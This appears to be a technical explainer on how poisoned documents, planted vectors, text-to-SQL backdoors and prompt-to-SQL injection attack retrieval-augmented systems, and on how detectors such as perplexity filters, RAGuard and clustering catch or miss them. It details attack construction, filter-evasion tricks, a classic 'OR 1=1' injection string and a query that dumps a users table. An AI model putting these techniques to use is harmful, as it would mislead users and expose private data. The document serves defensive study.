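# Detecting injection attacks in retrieval-augmented systems, from poisoned documents to model-written SQL

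## How these systems read documents and databases, and where an attacker can write

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches material relevant to a question and gives both to a language model, which writes the answer. The material can include information that was absent from the model's training, such as a company's private files or this morning's records. The system fetches it from a knowledge base, which may be a collection of documents or a relational database. Programs query relational databases in a language called SQL, and the model often has to write the query itself.

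Both arrangements let people other than the developer add text to the model's input. Someone who can add a document, fill in a form or ask a question may be able to change an answer or run a query on data they have no right to see. Defenders try to catch such attempts at every stage between the source and the answer, and what they can catch depends on how those stages work.

The example here is a job site like the one Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built for their tests in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. Its database has two tables. The `users` table holds names, email addresses and phone numbers. The `job_postings` table holds a title, salary, location and description for each job. Anyone can post a job and type any text in the description field. John posts jobs, Alice is looking for one, and a chatbot answers her questions.

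### A question to the documents

Suppose Alice asks which employers let people work from home. No column records that, but the answer is somewhere in the descriptions, so the site treats them as documents, along with its help pages and any files that employers upload.

The work starts before Alice arrives. A program splits the texts into passages of perhaps a paragraph each, and an embedding model converts every passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Embedding models learn to place texts of similar meaning close together. When the question comes in, the system embeds it too, and a component called the retriever compares it with the stored passages, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

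$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question and $p$ is the embedding of a passage. The retriever keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores, the "top k". Many systems then reorder these with a slower, more accurate model. Finally, ordinary code pastes the passages into a prompt with the developer's instructions and Alice's question, and the language model writes its answer from the whole prompt.

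The retrieval score measures how close a passage is in meaning to the query. It doesn't account for who wrote the passage or whether it is true, and planted-passage attacks such as PoisonedRAG exploit this.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into six stages: the outside sources, splitting and indexing, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the prompt, generation, and delivery of the response. It sorts 135 studies by the point at which each attack or defence acts. Of 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 study attacks that plant material before retrieval. Of 56 papers mainly about defences, only 4 study defences that work at that point, by controlling what enters the knowledge base or recording where it came from. Most published defences therefore start from a knowledge base that already contains the poison. These counts show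 what researchers choose to study and are weak evidence of what attackers do.

### A question to the database

Now Alice asks for the five highest-paying jobs in London. This calls for exact filtering and sorting, which SQL does well and similarity search does badly. Translating such a question into a query is called text-to-SQL. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define the task as finding the most probable query $\hat{Q}$ given a question $q$ and a schema $S$, the schema being the list of tables and their columns:

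$$\hat{Q}=\arg\max_{Q}\Pr(Q\mid q,S)$$

This formula does not include Alice's identity or permissions. A developer can add them to the system, but a model can do the task perfectly, as defined, without any information about who is asking.

Pedro and colleagues traced the steps in LangChain, a library that connects language models to other software. LangChain first sends the model a prompt with some instructions on writing good SQL, the schema, Alice's question and a form to complete, with fields for the query, the result and the answer. It halts the model at the result field, because otherwise the model would simply make up some rows. What the model has written by then is, in slightly simplified form:

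```sql
SELECT title, salary FROM job_postings
WHERE location = 'London' ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 5;
```

LangChain runs this on the database and gets five rows back, from a product manager at 120,000 down to a frontend developer at 80,000. It adds the rows to the prompt as text and calls the model a second time to fill in the answer.

So the rows end up in the same prompt as the instructions. These rows are harmless, but if Alice had asked what the jobs involve, the query would have fetched the `description` column and put John's free text in the prompt.

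The chatbot's database login also matters. In the test site, the chatbot used an account that could read every table and run any kind of statement, so the database could not distinguish Alice's requests from an administrator's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, warn of the same problem in data agents, which are models that answer analytical questions by running SQL and code in several steps. If everyone's requests pass through one shared account, each user can act with other users' privileges.

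LangChain calls a system that runs one query per question an SQL chain. Its SQL agent can run many queries for one question and read each result before writing the next query. Hostile text in a database row can corrupt the answer in either system, and in an agent it can also influence the next query.

### Who can write where

Wang and colleagues assume two types of attacker. One is an outside contributor of data, such as a supplier or someone who edits a web page the system uses. The other is an internal user who is malicious or whose account someone has taken over. Neither can change the model's weights, the system's code, its policies or the database software, so every attack has to come through data or questions. Most of the attacks they study need no inside accomplice, because the outsider plants the text and an innocent user later triggers it with an ordinary request.

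On the job site, the places where an attacker could write include schema comments, which are notes that a database stores with a table or column to explain what it contains.

| Place | Who could write there | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Anyone whose pages the site indexes | The retriever picks a passage and code pastes it into the prompt |
| Table cells | Anyone who posts a job | A query returns the cell among its rows |
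| Schema comments | Staff who can alter tables, or the supplier of an imported dataset | The comment can reach the model with the schema, before it writes any SQL |
| Uploaded files | An employer, or a user who wants a file analysed | The system indexes the file or opens it during a task |
| The question | Any user of the chatbot | It goes straight into the prompt |
| Training data of the text-to-SQL model | An insider at the model's supplier, or a contributor to the data | It changes the model itself, possibly long before the site exists |

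The last row falls outside what Wang and colleagues allow their attackers, and it is the hardest for the site's owner to inspect. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) describes how insiders at the supplier could add a few examples to the data used for fine-tuning (the extra training that fits a general model to one task), each pairing a trigger sentence with a harmful SQL command. The resulting model produces the planted command when someone enters the trigger, but it may still do well on regular test questions, so an accuracy test can miss the backdoor. A later review, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), covers TrojanSQL, a backdoor of this type with two variants. One appends a second query that fetches private data. The other adds a condition that is always true to the query's `WHERE` clause, a long-established SQL injection technique.

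### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection means getting a database to execute SQL of the attacker's choosing, and no language model need be involved. Suppose the job site has an old profile page that looks people up by gluing whatever a visitor types into a query, between two quotation marks. A visitor who types `John` gets John's email address. The textbook attacker types `John' OR '1'='1`, and the database receives this:

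```sql
SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = 'John' OR '1'='1';
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ended the name early, so the database parsed the rest as SQL. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the page returned everybody's address.

The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the developer writes `WHERE name = ?` and sends the value separately. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, explains that this forces the developer to define all the SQL code first and pass in the values later. The query's structure is therefore fixed before the visitor's text arrives, so the database looks for a person whose name is literally `John' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

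Parameters have limits even here. They cannot stand in for table or column names, and they do not check whether the visitor is entitled to the value. Somebody who changes a user number from 2 to 1 in a request has injected nothing, but will see user 1's data if the application's account can read it.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, for example in a chat box, and indirect when the text sits in material the model reads, as it could in John's description field. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, credit Perez and Ribeiro with first demonstrating the direct form and Greshake and colleagues with extending it to the indirect form.

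The name "prompt injection" suggests a similarity to SQL injection, a comparison the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C on the centre's site, starts with a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. As in the profile page example, data is treated as instructions. A database engine can tell the two apart, however, and parameterised queries work by enforcing that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It receives the developer's instructions, the CV and the hidden sentence as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers therefore have no character to escape and no slot where text is guaranteed to stay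 data.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. The claim is about current models. Training a model to put the developer's instructions first, or marking off outside text, makes attacks harder, but on this argument neither is a guarantee. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that somebody with fewer privileges may always be able to mislead, and therefore advises limiting what a misled model can do. The post quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. On the job site, a chatbot that has just read John's description should be able to do only what John can do.

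Could the developer at least parameterise the SQL that the model writes? It helps very little. Suppose a user asks the chatbot for everything in the users table, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT name, email, phone_number FROM users;
```

This statement is valid SQL, with no quotation mark closed early and no value to send separately. In Alice's query, the developer could replace `'London'` with a question mark, but the attacker doesn't need to insert code through the city. Parameters protect a structure that the developer fixed in advance, whereas in text-to-SQL the model chooses the structure, including which tables and columns to use and whether to read or delete. The attacker doesn't need to know SQL either, since, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out, the model turns a plain-language request into the command. Researchers call this prompt-to-SQL (P2SQL) injection.

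OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists running model-generated SQL "without proper parameterization" as a vulnerability. Parameterization makes sense where the developer writes the queries and the model only supplies values. A job site could give its chatbot a couple of dozen fixed queries to choose from and regain parameterization's protection against SQL injection. But the chatbot would lose the ability to answer questions nobody had foreseen, which is the usual reason for installing text-to-SQL.

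In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, it ranks prompt injection first, excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs) third, data and model poisoning fifth, vector and embedding weaknesses ninth and improper output handling tenth. Prompt injection ranks first because of expert judgement. It would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it hard, which leaves fewer clean cases in the public record. That may well be right, but there would also be few recorded incidents if attackers had seldom tried. For now, most evidence on how well the defences work comes from tests.

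### How tests measure attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal, such as making the chatbot tell Alice that there are no jobs. One attempt proves little, because a model's output varies from run to run. Pedro and colleagues ran each of their attacks 30 times, even with the model's temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The rate also depends on how the goal is defined. If the model writes a harmful query and the database refuses it, the attack counts as a success only if the goal was to get the query written.

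A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. If a knowledge base has 100,000 passages, 10 of them poisoned, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags on average 9.5 poisoned passages and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and someone has to read all the flagged passages or throw away good material.

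A high detection rate can also mislead when the attacker can try again. If a detector has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker can learn from each refusal. Researchers therefore give most weight to adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

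## How planted passages get retrieved and change the answer

Suppose John wants the chatbot to tell Alice, falsely, that his company is the only one on the site that lets people work from home. He can only write this claim into his own job descriptions. For the attack to work, that text has to rank among the top k passages for Alice's question, and the model has to give John's answer instead of the one in the honest postings.

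Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and built on them the attack from which most later work starts. Write $Q$ for the target question, $R$ for the answer the attacker wants, $\mathcal{D}$ for the knowledge base, $\Gamma$ for the planted passages and $\mathcal{E}_k$ for the top k. A planted passage $P$ should then satisfy

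$$P\in\mathcal{E}_k(Q;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{LLM}(Q,\{P\})=R$$

In the second formula, $P$ is the only passage the model receives. In real use, the model also receives legitimate passages, which makes it harder for $P$ to produce $R$, but Zou and colleagues reason that a passage that produces $R$ by itself is more likely to produce it alongside others.

The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question is very close to it in meaning but gives the model no reason to answer $R$. So PoisonedRAG joins two pieces of text, $P=S\oplus I$, where $S$ gets the passage retrieved and $I$ steers the answer toward $R$.

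To make $I$, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting the false answer, then gave those words to a model along with the question. If the model didn't answer $R$, they tried again. This took between one and three attempts on average. In the black-box form of the attack, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and simply uses the question itself as $S$. In the white-box form, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a site uses a public embedding model, and searches for the text that scores best:

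$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that embed questions and passages. Neither form requires reading the knowledge base or querying the site's own model.

### What the 90% figure means

Zou and colleagues used three public question sets and their text collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They took 100 questions from each set and planted five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The white-box attack did no better, at 97%, 94% and 90%, so an attacker who knows the question seems to gain little from knowing the retriever.

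On Natural Questions, both parts of the planted passage, the question and the false claim, contributed to the attack's success. When the passage contained only the question, the retriever returned it every time, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. When it contained only the false claim, the retriever returned about half the planted passages, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the false claim alone was enough.

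The system in these tests also retrieved five passages per question, the same number as the attacker planted, so on Natural Questions 96% of the passages the model read were planted. The main result shows that five short texts can outrank millions of others, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model does when accurate and false passages disagree.

In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) reran the black-box attack with GPT-3.5-turbo and 50 retrieved passages, of which at most five were planted for the question. It still succeeded on 67%, 87% and 64% of questions. Because the model also changed, it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the extra passages, but a large majority of genuine passages in the prompt clearly did not prevent the attack from working on most questions.

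John must also guess what Alice will ask, though not her exact words. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after the passages were in place, the attack's success rate fell only to 87%, 93% and 79%. All the questions had short factual answers. An open question such as "Which of these jobs would suit me?" would be harder to attack, or at least harder to score.

### False facts, instructions and refusals

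PoisonedRAG plants a passage that makes a false claim but contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands won't catch it. A defender has to notice that the claim is wrong or that it conflicts with other passages.

John could instead plant an instruction telling the model what to say whenever someone asks about working from home. Zou and colleagues tried this as a comparison, including the target question in the planted text so that the retriever would find the text. The attack succeeded on 62%, 93% and 71% of questions. An instruction is easier to spot, because job descriptions don't normally address a language model. Attackers can also store instructions in table cells.

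John might instead want the chatbot to refuse to answer when Alice asks about a rival's vacancies. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted "blocker" document can cause this. The attack aimed for three familiar kinds of refusal, which cite a lack of information, safety, or the need to avoid giving false information. This loosens the generation condition, since any reply that amounts to a refusal will do.

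Shafran and colleagues made blockers in three ways, which *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists as separate attacks. The first was to write a plain instruction to ignore the other passages. The second was to have GPT-4 write a text that would cause the refusal. The third was to search for a text, starting from 50 filler tokens. At each step, a program picks a random position, tries 32 replacement tokens there and asks the system the target question with each version. It keeps the version that produces the reply closest to the desired refusal, and repeats this for up to 1,000 steps. The resulting text often worked better than the plain instruction. But the search can take tens of thousands of questions and constant edits to one document, which should be noticeable if the site keeps logs.

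Refusals caused by planted passages are hard to detect from their content. Users can't check a refusal against the facts as they could a wrong answer, and models refuse often enough that one more looks normal. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable to this attack, because it exploits their readiness to refuse.

Newer models resist the older refusal attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested these attacks on Natural Questions in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*. The blocker search's success rate fell from 63.7% on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to 21.5% on GPT-5.2. The rate for an attack that plants a harmful instruction to provoke a refusal fell from 74.8% to 5.6%. With a prompt-injection filter in front of GPT-5.2, neither attack succeeded more than 5% of the time.

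The TabooRAG attack plants one passage per question, with no instructions or strange text. The passage invents a risk or legal restriction around the subject, so that the model treats a harmless question as one it shouldn't answer. The attacker writes and tests the passage on a stand-in system without ever probing the real one, which works because models from different companies refuse for similar reasons. Across nine models and three question sets, TabooRAG's success after filtering was 67.3% higher, in relative terms, than the average of the best earlier attack in each setting.

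### One passage instead of five

The CorruptRAG attack, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one passage per question, because five near-identical job descriptions would look odd and some sites allow only one. The passage presents the correct answer as out of date.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands this into a more detailed story. The planted passage first acknowledges the accepted answer, then describes invented events that overturned it, and finally says that a list of authorities now agree on the new answer. Relying on such a passage is somewhat reasonable, since one of the main purposes of retrieval is to keep answers up to date. The attack succeeded on 86–91% of Natural Questions items, 74–80% of HotpotQA items and 61–63% of MS-MARCO items, depending on which of four small models wrote the answer. PoisonedRAG, when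 limited to one passage, succeeded on only 30–46% of Natural Questions items.

Planted passages were unusually easy to retrieve in these tests. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 legitimate passages alongside the 100 planted ones, so planted passages made up nearly half the index. The MS-MARCO test is more informative because its index held 9,139 legitimate passages. A planted passage still reached the top five for 66% of questions, only slightly above the attack's success rate. The 66% figure is rough because it includes passages planted for other questions, but it suggests that the model usually followed the planted text once it was retrieved.

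PoisonedRAG's planted passages ranked first more often than ToxicRAG's, but the attack succeeded less often. On Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG. With Llama-3-8B writing the answers, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 32% of questions and ToxicRAG on 88%.

An attacker who plants two passages can avoid stating the false claim in either. Suppose one says that John's company won a flexible-working award, and the other says that the award went to the only employer on the site that allows home working. Neither says that John's company allows home working, but a model that reads both will infer it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built attacks of this form in *InceptionRAG*. The attacks succeeded on 88.0% of Natural Questions items and 90.3% of HotpotQA items when two of the ten retrieved passages were planted and the model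 was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models, which usually reason better, were more vulnerable.

Each passage also has an ending that claims authority or urges the model to connect the two texts. The attacker may use up to 25 trial queries per question to tune this ending.

### Getting past a reranker

Some systems reorder the retrieved passages with a second model, called a reranker. The retriever embeds the question and each passage separately, but the reranker processes them together, so it can detect that a question added to the front of a paragraph doesn't belong there.

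Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, fetched 100 candidates per question and used a reranker they had trained only on harmless examples to choose five. Before reranking, they appended the target question to every candidate, which cancels the advantage a planted passage gets from copying the question. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B and five planted passages per question.

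| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, full access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The new attack's passage still begins with a copy of the question, but the rest is written like a short encyclopedia entry that answers the question immediately and stays on topic. An attacker with access to the reranker's parameters can also change a few characters, about 1% of the text, to raise the passage's score. With one such passage per question, the attack succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions items and 31.6% of MS-MARCO items.

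An attacker may not need full access to the target's reranker. On HotpotQA, passages tuned against one reranker succeeded 72.8% of the time against that reranker and 65.8% of the time against another. So a reranker stops poisoned passages that weren't tuned against one, with little overhead, but an attacker who can tune passages on a public reranker regains most of the lost success.

### Vectors that turn up for almost any question

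The attacks described so far all target questions the attacker has guessed. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents the "Black-Hole" attack, which removes the need to guess by planting embeddings directly, close to the middle of the stored ones.

It may seem odd that the middle is a good place to be found. Take two independent embeddings $x_i$ and $x_j$ from the same distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $c$ be the average of all $n$ stored embeddings. Then

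$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2=2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma,\qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert x_i-c\rVert^2=\Big(1-\tfrac1n\Big)\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$$

An embedding's squared distance to the centre of all the embeddings is on average about half its squared distance to another embedding. In two or three dimensions this hardly matters, because with enough points some neighbour will be nearer than the centre. But embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where distances cluster tightly around their averages, so the centre can be nearer to a typical embedding than any of its real neighbours are. Almost no real passages have embeddings near the centre. Li and colleagues found the same pattern under cosine similarity.

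As the collection grows, a real vector is more likely to be closer to the query than one planted at the collection's centre. Planting all the vectors at that single centre gave the attacker only about 30% of the top-10 places. Li and colleagues therefore divided the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors at the centre of each. Planted vectors equal in number to 1% of the collection then took 65–81% of the top-10 places on HotpotQA and 30–58% on MS-MARCO. In the attacker's best result, 94.4% of questions had at least one planted vector in the top 10.

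That last figure, the paper's success rate, measures only retrieval, so it isn't comparable with the 97% for PoisonedRAG, which counts changed answers. One per cent is also a lot of material, about 52,000 vectors for HotpotQA. In a test on a full question-answering system, answer quality (an F1 score out of 100) fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set. The attack can therefore spoil answers on a large scale, but these scores don't show that an attacker can choose the answers.

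John couldn't do this from the job form, because he supplies only text and the site's own model computes the embedding. The attacker needs write access to the vector store, or a victim who imports a dataset with ready-made embeddings. Such datasets are common on public platforms. When Li and colleagues poisoned copies of three of them, planted vectors ranked in the top 10 results for at least 93% of questions.

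An attacker who can't read the stored embeddings can estimate where to place a planted vector by running public questions through the same embedding model. On a collection of 138 million documents, this put a planted vector in the top 10 for 89.8% of questions, more than the 75.6% with full access. The method works badly where users' questions closely resemble the stored passages, as they did in four of the 14 datasets.

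Defenders have paid little attention to attacks this broad. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack papers target future questions or stored records that the attacker can't specify in advance, but only 2 of 56 defence papers address such cases.

### The traces each attack leaves

However well an attacker words a planted passage, it still has to be retrieved and change what the model does. Munir and colleagues base their defence on this. A PoisonedRAG passage has to lie close to the question under a particular embedding model, combine text that gets it retrieved with a payload, and make a claim that competes with what the model learned in training. A detector can test for each of these requirements, and the other attacks have their own.

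| What the attacker plants | What a detector can look for | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | A passage that echoes the question and contradicts other sources | No other source covers the subject |
| An instruction | Sentences that tell a model what to do | The attacker words the order as ordinary prose |
| A cause for refusal | The system refuses with the passage and answers without it | The restriction is real |
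| A claim split over two passages | A conclusion that appears only when the model reads both | The detector reads one passage at a time |
| A vector near a centre | A passage that comes up for unrelated questions, or whose embedding doesn't match its text | The test questions differ from real ones, or the site can't recompute the embedding |

Whether a detector finds planted vectors depends on what it uses as test queries. Li and colleagues tested a detector for Black-Hole vectors that runs a small sample of the stored embeddings as queries, counts how often each stored vector is retrieved, and removes those retrieved unusually often. On HotpotQA, this cut the planted share of the top-10 results from 77.0% to 7.1%. When the attacker had worked from public questions, the share fell only from 93.4% to 91.9%. The detector seldom retrieved those planted vectors because they lay where questions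 tend to fall, while its sample consisted of passages. Repeating the test with logged user questions would be an obvious next step.

More generally, Xu and colleagues note that many detectors assume poisoned text looks abnormal, but newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the collection.

John's lie is also hard to detect because it concerns a private matter. A general-purpose model has probably learned nothing about which employers on this site allow home working, so it has no information that contradicts the claim. The only conflicting evidence is in other employers' postings, and the retriever may not have fetched them. The site records which account submitted the text, and rewording the text can't change that record, but the record helps only if the indexing program stored it with the passage.

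## Detecting poisoned passages from their text and embeddings

When the retriever returns John's job description for Alice's question, the site can still block it before the language model reads it. A filter between the retriever and the model can score each retrieved passage and discard the suspicious ones. Most of the filters below use only the question, the wording of the passages and their embeddings. They run on every question, including the great majority that nobody has attacked, so each false positive removes a legitimate passage that the model could have used in its answer.

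### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The filter runs the passage through a small model, usually GPT-2, and records the probability the model gives to each token after the tokens before it. For a passage of $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.004, and the perplexity is $0.004^{-1/4}$, or about 4. If each token instead had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000.

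Attacks that search for tokens to raise a similarity score tend to produce text with high perplexity, which means a language model rates it as improbable. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) set the filter's perplexity threshold at 200, because earlier work had found that such texts score above 1,000 on MS-MARCO. The filter removed at least 99.6% of white-box PoisonedRAG passages. It did much worse against AdvDecoding, an attack in which a language model proposes the tokens and the attacker keeps those that read naturally, removing between 2% and 87% of passages depending on the retriever and the question set.

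Black-box PoisonedRAG doesn't search for tokens, and its fluent passages have low perplexity under GPT-2. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested several filters on the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless retrieved passages missed every planted passage, and one set to flag 5% still missed 81%. Yang and colleagues likewise found that their reranker attack produced passages too close to ordinary text for a perplexity filter to work.

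Running GPT-2 over ten passages took Kumar and Sahaym about half a second per question on a desktop processor.

### RAGuard: two halves and a wider search

Computing perplexity over a whole passage can hide a strange part of it. A passage with 10 tokens of probability 0.001 and 90 of probability 0.1 has a perplexity of about 16, compared with 10 for the ordinary tokens alone. If all the strange tokens are in the first half, scoring the halves separately gives about 25 for the first and 10 for the second.

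Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter called RAGuard on this idea. It retrieves $N=3k$ passages instead of $k$, which means 15 instead of 5 in their tests. It splits each passage $R$ into two halves and computes $f$, the logarithm of the perplexity, for each half. Two scores follow:

$$\mathrm{PD}(R)=f(R_1)-f(R_2),\qquad \mathrm{PM}(R)=\max\big(f(R_1),f(R_2)\big)$$

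PD detects a passage when one half is stranger than the other, and PM detects one when both halves are strange but differ little. A third score measures the passage's similarity to the question, because planted passages are often suspiciously close to it. RAGuard drops every passage that fails any of these tests and gives the model the best five that remain.

RAGuard sets its thresholds using 1,000 passages drawn at random from the knowledge base. It flags the top and bottom 2.5% for PD and the top 2.5% for the other two scores, so it could flag up to 10% of harmless passages. Cheng and colleagues say they took the similarity threshold from the same random sample. Taken literally, this would flag nearly every retrieved passage, because the retriever has already picked the passages most similar to the question. Kumar and Sahaym took their thresholds from harmless passages retrieved for other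 questions, which seems the sensible approach.

The wider search also helps by itself, since five planted passages leave room for at least ten harmless ones. The benefit ends when there are few relevant harmless passages to retrieve. In these tests, most questions had no more than five, and accuracy fell once the attacker planted more than seven passages.

Against white-box PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question, Cheng and colleagues report:

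| Question set | Detection rate | False positive rate | Detection rate without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96.2% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 92.4% | 3.9% | 57.6% |
| HotpotQA | 94.1% | 9.9% | 73.6% |

Perplexity over the whole passage, used alone, detected only 41–59% of poisoned passages and flagged 40–70% of harmless ones. That is far worse than Kim and colleagues found for a similar attack. One likely reason is that they started their token search from 30 blanks, while the original PoisonedRAG code starts from the question, which probably leaves more readable text.

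When there was no attack, RAGuard flagged 2.5–6.3% of the passages in these three sets, or somewhat less than one harmless passage per batch of 15. It added little to the running time.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RAGuard against two adaptive attacks. It detected 92–96% of new texts that GPT-4 wrote to support the false answer, and 98–99% of planted passages that people rewrote by hand. These are weak tests, because in neither did the attacker score drafts with the filter and revise them until they passed. A theorem in the paper guarantees a minimum accuracy, but the bound printed for five passages is at most about 3%.

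*RAGuard* (2026) is a defence that trains the retriever on poisoned examples and adds a filter at answering time. It shares its name with a benchmark of misleading retrievals, so a search for the name may find either one.

### Passages that resemble each other

RAGuard compares each passage with the question. Other filters compare the passages with one another. An attacker who plants five passages for one question usually ends up with similar texts, because they all make the same claim and are all tailored to match that question. *BiRD* (2026) describes dense clusters of planted passages among widely scattered harmless ones.

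Searching for identical copies achieves little, because the attacker can have a model word each passage differently. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, instead clusters the embeddings of the retrieved passages with k-means and removes a cluster that is too tight. Its similarity thresholds are fixed, so it needs no sample of clean data. RAGDefender estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted, then removes that number of passages, choosing the most tightly clustered ones.

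Harmless passages can also resemble each other, which can lead to false positives. When Cheng and colleagues ran TrustRAG against PoisonedRAG, it detected 92–98% of planted passages but also flagged 55–69% of harmless ones. Kumar and Sahaym measured false positive rates from 1% on a medical collection to 67% on a financial one. A job site would be a hard case, since a supermarket chain might post the same description for 50 branches. *GuardRAG* (2026), which also removes suspicious clusters, lists the problem of similar harmless passages among its limitations.

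CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG each plant a single passage, which forms no cluster to detect. An attacker with several passages can also spread out their embeddings. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cuts a false text and a harmless one into pieces, combines them, and replaces some of the harmless words with others that push the embeddings apart. It also leaves out the copied question. TrustRAG could still reduce the attack's success, but only by removing so much that answers to questions that depend on retrieval became much worse.

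### Deleting the copied question

Kumar and Sahaym tested how much these filters depend on the question that PoisonedRAG copies into each passage. They deleted the question from the original Natural Questions passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the edited passages. As a baseline, they included a trivial detector that mostly searches each passage for the question.

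| Filter | Detected, question copied | Detected, question deleted | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 0% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 80.9% | 23.7% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering step | 100% | 93.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 95.5% | 82.8% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 32.2% | 1.1% | 0.5%, 0.9% |
| Search for the question | 100% | 11.8% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

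The trivial search beat RAGuard on both measures as long as the planted passages contained the question. Removing the question requires no model and no knowledge of the retriever, yet it eliminated most of RAGuard's detections. Clustering was much less affected, because five passages making the same claim still have similar embeddings without the question. But on the medical collection, padding the planted passages to normal length with shuffled words cut the detection rate of TrustRAG's clustering step from 100% to 17%.

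The test was small, with 40 questions, about 24,000 passages and one retriever, and Kumar and Sahaym had to rebuild RAGuard from its description. But they also examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that at least eight used planted passages containing the target question. A detection rate near 100% in such a test may mean only that the filter can recognise a copied question. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use.

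### GMTP: testing the words that raise the score

Kim and colleagues designed GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) to detect attacks that search for tokens. Unlike perplexity, which treats every token alike, GMTP finds the tokens that most influence the retriever and checks whether they fit the text. It works on each retrieved passage $d$ as follows.

1. The program computes the similarity between the question $q$ and the passage, then works backwards through the retriever to find how sensitive that score is to each token $t$. With $e_t$ for the token's entry in the retriever's word table, the sensitivity is
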